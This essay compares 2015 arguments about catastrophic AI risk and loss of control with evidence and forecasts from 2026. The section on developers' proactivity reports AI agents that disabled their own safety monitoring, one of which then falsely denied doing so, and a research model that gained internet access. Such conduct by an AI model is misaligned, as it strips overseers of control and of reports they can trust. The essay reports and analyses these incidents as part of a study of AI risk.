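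At Stanford in February 2026, Horvitz said AI would change the "trajectory of human existence", but he talked mostly about medicine, work and faked video. When an audience member asked about safety assessments, he said the companies producing the models would at some point "become like electric power companies". The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) took him to mean that these companies cannot guarantee safety in every use of their products.

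In 2015 Horvitz relied on what "we" would do, but by 2026 the people deploying AI included many customers whom no laboratory supervises. The comparison with electricity fits accidents and misuse by those customers better than it fits loss of control, because electricity does not pursue goals and a company could lose control of a model before any customer had used it.

### Have developers been proactive?

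People have so far kept control of AI in the sense that matters most, since nobody has reported a system that its developers permanently failed to stop. But there have been temporary losses of control, which Dietterich and Horvitz had wanted researchers to study. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), described two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

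Both agents misjudged what people wanted, as the airport car did, even though language models have far more common sense than any program of 2015. The false denial is a problem for another proposed remedy, a system that watches itself for faults, because such a system is of little use if people cannot trust its reports.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their makers did not intend. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was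 not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Horvitz expected people to keep control because developers would take care. METR's review covered only one company, but it is a problem for that argument because the reviewers were reassured mostly by what the models could not yet do, and that protection will weaken as the models improve. The reviewers also did not find the high degree of assurance that Horvitz had asked for in 2015.

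Developers have taken some of the care Horvitz predicted. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. The earlier review matters because the research model got onto the internet before OpenAI had deployed it at all. However, the pause was not "proactive" in the usual sense, because it came after something had gone wrong.

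Anthropic acted without waiting for an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend. This is the clearest example of the foresight Horvitz was counting on, but the benefit may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A much longer delay would give rivals time to overtake Anthropic on what Horvitz called a "competitive battlefield" in the same 2015 video.

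## Why many AI researchers thought the worry misplaced

Erik Sofge answered Gates in Popular Science in the same week as the AMA. He welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015" and printed the views of four people who built AI: Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, who had founded the start-up Vicarious; Yann LeCun of Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio, who ran a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal. LeCun and Bengio were pioneers of deep learning, the method of training neural networks that later made chatbots possible. Sofge wrote that he had picked the four for their research experience, not their published opinions.

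Musk had invested in Vicarious to "keep an eye on what's going on", so Sofge asked what the company was doing to guard against superintelligence. Its founders believed that superintelligence "isn't something that will be created suddenly or by accident". Sofge concluded that they were not paying attention to the subject. He overstated this. George (2016) later wrote that Vicarious had contributed to the 2015 open letter and its research document.

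LeCun complained that people confused intelligence with autonomy. Some had asked what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he said that most of them "are not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists", but he did not answer their question. Bengio thought researchers were far from building a machine with even the intelligence of a mouse, and would be "baffled" if they could do so soon.

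In March, Sherman (2015) collected five more views for Fortune in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*. One was Horvitz's remark from the January video. Jeff Hawkins, founder of the machine intelligence company Numenta, predicted that there would be no intelligence explosion and no existential threat in the coming decades. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried about trading programs crashing the economy, but thought it unrealistic to fear computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us".

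The other two addressed different questions. The economist David Autor argued that machines lacked the common sense and creativity to replace most workers. The ethicist Deborah Johnson pointed out that people decide which tasks to delegate to a military drone and whether it is reliable enough to do them.

### Did AI researchers know better?

Popular Science appealed to researchers' authority in its headline, "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought such articles kept quoting the same few people. In May 2015 he replied on Slate Star Codex with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of ten living researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or a coming leap in machine intelligence. He limited the list to leading professors and well-respected scientists in industry.

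Stuart Russell and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, were both on the list. Legg expected AI to pass the human level in the mid-2020s, after which the risks would start to matter in practice. He and his co-founders had sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that Google set up an AI ethics board. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

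Alexander's list disproves the claim that no serious researcher was worried, but it does not show how common the worry was, because he chose people for their views. Some were not alarmed, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed the prospect. Alexander also cited a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which AI researchers on average put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%. He acknowledged that people who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to respond.

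Alexander also found that the two camps wanted much the same thing. Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that LeCun and Bengio had both signed the 2015 open letter. Alexander quotes LeCun as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, "we still need to think about it". Neither camp wanted to panic or ban research. They disagreed about whether the problem could wait until it was closer, or whether machines might improve so fast that people would need a solution ready beforehand.

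Critics emphasized that Gates was not an AI researcher. Ramez Naam, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, said that as far as he knew, neither Gates, Musk nor Hawking had worked substantially with AI. But Naam had regularly briefed Gates on progress in search at Microsoft, so Gates had some familiarity with the technology.

Technical credentials matter most in judging how far existing programs are from human ability. They matter less in judging what would happen after programs reached it, since designing a good image classifier doesn't teach anyone how to restrain a machine smarter than its designers. The objection to Gates is fair for his Reddit answer, because he gave no argument there and readers had only his reputation to rely on. He did give an argument at Boao, and a critic would have to answer it regardless of who made it.

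Researchers have biases too. One of Alexander's readers suggested that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, much as believers in Martian life may be drawn to astrophysics. Alexander replied that if you dismiss worried researchers as biased and worried outsiders as ignorant, "you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader objected that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. An essay at Econlib drew a more useful lesson from the rival lists of experts, arguing that if they disagree this much, nobody knows enough to rule the danger out.

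### Could it happen by accident?

Dietterich (2015), *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, gave the most careful version of Vicarious's argument. Dietterich thought that talk of an "intelligence explosion" makes it sound as if researchers were piling up a dangerous material that might go off by itself. He argued that somebody would instead have to build a very particular kind of system to cause one.

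The system would need to run experiments to learn much that people did not already know, except in mathematics and parts of physics, which pure reasoning can extend. The experiments would have to keep turning up shortcuts, because the computation needed to solve most interesting problems grows exponentially with their size. The system would then have to use those shortcuts to design better computers and algorithms, and give its designs the freedom and resources to repeat the process.

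Dietterich thought that only the final step, granting autonomy, was dangerous, and he knew of no system that had taken it. He proposed limiting the resources a new system may use, which he called easy in practice because engineers do it every day. LeCun similarly argued that catastrophe would take "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. Muehlhauser quotes this argument in a reply to LeCun.

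Horvitz agreed with most of this. He and Dietterich used the point about exponential costs in their October essay, and Slate Star Codex cites an NPR interview in which Horvitz compared fears of a virtual receptionist taking over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. He also trusted developers much as LeCun did.

Dietterich's argument is stronger against the idea that a search engine might suddenly become superintelligent by itself than against the possibility that a company builds a self-improving system on purpose, because each of his steps is useful, and then accidentally loses control of it. Limiting resources has also turned out to be harder than he expected, as OpenAI found in September 2026 when a research model gained internet access. Slow progress does not guarantee a warning either. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), who were also sceptical of an intelligence explosion, wrote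 that AI advances in "irregular, and often unanticipated spurts".

### Would a clever machine want power?

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program can beat any human player without having any goal outside the game. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, but engineers don't need to copy it. LeCun made a similar point in 2018, saying that the desire to take over the world is correlated with testosterone, not intelligence, according to AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*.

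Naam added a commercial reason. Nobody would buy a self-driving car that had its own opinions and might refuse to go to certain neighbourhoods.

But Bostrom's smiling-face machine has no lust for power either; it pursues a goal that people gave it. Steve Omohundro, another researcher on Alexander's list, argued that advanced systems would tend to develop the same basic drives whatever their goals. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for work on deep learning, explained one of these drives in 2023. He said a machine that can set its own subgoals would soon see that gaining control is a good one, "because it helps you achieve other goals". The machine would not have to be conscious or malicious to do this.

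Naam was right that customers do not want a car with its own opinions, but many now want agents that finish long tasks without supervision, which is a kind of autonomy. Finding out how strongly such systems will seek control requires experiments, since neither Etzioni's distinction nor Omohundro's argument can settle the question.

Horvitz held only part of this view, since the airport car in his essays with Dietterich did harm without any malevolence.

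### The harm that alarm could do

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. They won 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees, ahead of both campaigners for a ban on killer robots and states that had banned red light cameras. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, feared that such warnings would frighten policymakers and reduce support for research (ITIF, 2016). IBTimes UK grouped Gates with the winners, but the announcement named only Musk and Hawking.

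The worry behind the award had some basis in history, though a public vote is not evidence about AI. AI funding had collapsed before when the field fell short of expectations, and LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Horvitz shared the concern and had put it on the Stanford study's agenda.

The feared collapse in AI funding never happened. Companies now spend far more on AI than they did in 2015, and the warnings brought money into safety research, including $10 million from Musk. Atkinson himself remarked on the irony that hardly anyone had invested as much in AI research as Musk. The complaint applies even less to Gates, since he opposed slowing AI down at the time.

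### Was it too early to start?

In the best-known comparison of 2015, Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that trying to stop AI from turning evil would be like trying to solve overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be terribly overcrowded in a few centuries, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. He was much more worried about machines displacing workers.

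Andrew Ng thought human-level AI was remote, partly because translation programs still translated worse than people despite having processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He concluded that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". If so, anyone designing safeguards in 2015 would have to do it without knowing how the AI would work.

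Russell replied that experts are bad at judging when a breakthrough will come. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. With a range that wide, it makes sense to prepare for both early and late dates. Crowding on Mars would also build up slowly enough for the colonists to respond, while a machine that improves itself might advance too quickly for that.

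Horvitz agreed with Russell on this point. He thought the danger was remote, but told NPR that even a small chance of such scenarios made it "worth investing time and effort to be proactive".

### The timetable in 2026

One of the different algorithms Ng was waiting for was already being developed. LeCun recalls in a 2026 article for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that Bengio's laboratory highlighted "attention mechanisms" in 2015, which let a program focus on the most relevant data. They became the basis of the transformers used in today's language models.

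By 2026 AI was solving famous problems in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), although a mathematician disputes the credit for the method. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of spaces, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

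These results undermine the assumption that AI would have to match a mouse before it could rival a mathematician. They do not exactly refute Bengio's remark about the mouse, since proving a theorem does not test what a mouse is good at, such as finding food and getting around an unfamiliar room. The results are weaker evidence about the rest of science, because mathematics is one of the exceptions Dietterich allowed, where reasoning can extend knowledge without experiments.

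Forecasters still disagree about timing, but over a much shorter period than Ng's centuries. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, the sort of feedback Dietterich had described.

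Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Even 2040 is earlier than the dates Gates implied in 2015, though Gates was talking about when AI would become a concern, not when it could do all work.

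In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects, so the date of a technical breakthrough is the wrong thing to watch. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This is probably the strongest surviving version of the argument that the danger is distant. It applies well to jobs, since a hospital may take years to reorganize around a new tool. It applies less well to loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory before any hospital had bought the tool.

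### Bengio and LeCun since 2015

In 2012, Bengio said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, but added "ask me again in 10 years", according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). He was still unconcerned in 2018, when he said that scenarios of self-improving superintelligence were "not compatible with how we build AI right now".

Language models changed Bengio's view. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and in April he said he would probably not have signed it a year earlier. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes him as citing "an unexpected acceleration". In May he told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but more optimistic, as Fortune (2023) reported. By 2024 he was warning about loss of control among many other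 risks. His change of view counts against the argument from distance in particular, because he had made that argument himself and gave the speed of progress as his reason for dropping it.

LeCun's view has hardly changed. The essay *Munk AI debate* analyses a public debate in which he and Bengio took opposite sides on whether AI research poses an existential threat. In 2023 LeCun called the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown" and compared the proposed pause to obscurantism, though he was willing to regulate products. TechSpot reports that he dismissed the idea that AI will become clever enough to threaten humanity as "complete B.S.", arguing that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

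The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems cannot reason. They don't affect LeCun's other argument, that people would still control AI even if it became superintelligent, which he repeated at an Nvidia conference in March 2025, according to Entrepreneur. Horvitz had also predicted in 2015 that people would keep control of AI, but LeCun explicitly included superintelligent AI. Nobody has built such a system yet, so his prediction can't be tested.
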